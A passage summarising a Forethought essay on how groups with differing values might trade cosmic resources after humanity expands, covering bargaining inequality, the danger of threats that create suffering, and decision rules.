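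The deal works because the two groups want different things. If two groups both want every galaxy, one for happy lives and the other for shrines, neither can gain much by trading. Similar values can make trade harder. Two people who care only about worship but serve different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Groups can sometimes share resources. For example, if one values bliss and the other wisdom, they can create people who have both. But Forethought thinks this is unlikely to work well if each group wants something very specific.

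People who want as many galaxies as possible for good ends may also face a lot of competition. Forethought guesses that if one person in 1,000 has such altruistic wishes, these altruists might make up about one in 100 of the people whose wants grow in step with resources. If trade didn't help and each person had an equal share, the altruists would control only about 1 per cent of the resources those people divide among themselves.

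*Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a real disagreement of this kind. Some people think a great future has to remain recognizably human, while others hope for worthy successors with radically different values. The two sides might be able to trade by settling in different places, but this trade would fail if either side thought the other's future was bad enough to prevent.

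### Hard bargains and threats

Trade can work well even when the groups start out unequal. In the table, the homebodies can own as little as 1 per cent of everything and still get all of the Milky Way, because their few distant galaxies are worth more to the expanders than the Milky Way is. But the expanders could instead offer only one more percentage point of the Milky Way for all of those galaxies. The homebodies would gain by accepting, but their score would rise only from 10 to 14. Compared with trading away the whole Milky Way, this deal gains the expanders less than a tenth of a point and leaves the homebodies 86 points worse off. Homebodies who own nothing can't trade and depend entirely on charity. If one small group holds all the power, it is also less likely to include anyone with the right values, and nobody outside it can bargain for the values it has missed.

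Threats could do even more damage. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless he gives her some of his resources. If he does, she may spend them on things he thinks worthless, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, he would probably have preferred a world without Alice. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they have even if nobody carries out a threat.

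If people carried out even a few threats, the harm could outweigh everything else. By the same arithmetic as in the CEV example, if 1 per cent of the galaxies went to creating suffering, and each did as much harm as 100 happy galaxies do good, the future would be slightly worse than an empty universe. Someone who gives suffering no extra weight would see a loss of only about 2 per cent. Forethought therefore thinks people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifices, but it isn't sure that everyone would accept a legal system able to prevent them, or that such a system would last. Little has been published on the problem, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

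Despite these problems, some of the essay's arguments made MacAskill more hopeful. He once thought that if humanity survives, the future's expected value is less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, then settled on 5 to 10 per cent after further analysis.

The rules for reaching decisions affect how much people gain from trade. A majority could ban something it cares little about but a minority values above everything else, destroying the minority's best future for almost no benefit. Timing also matters, because people who aren't yet rich may be happy to exchange their claims on distant galaxies for a comfortable life. Once they have that life, extra resources can only go to wants that have no limit, so they will be much harder to satisfy.
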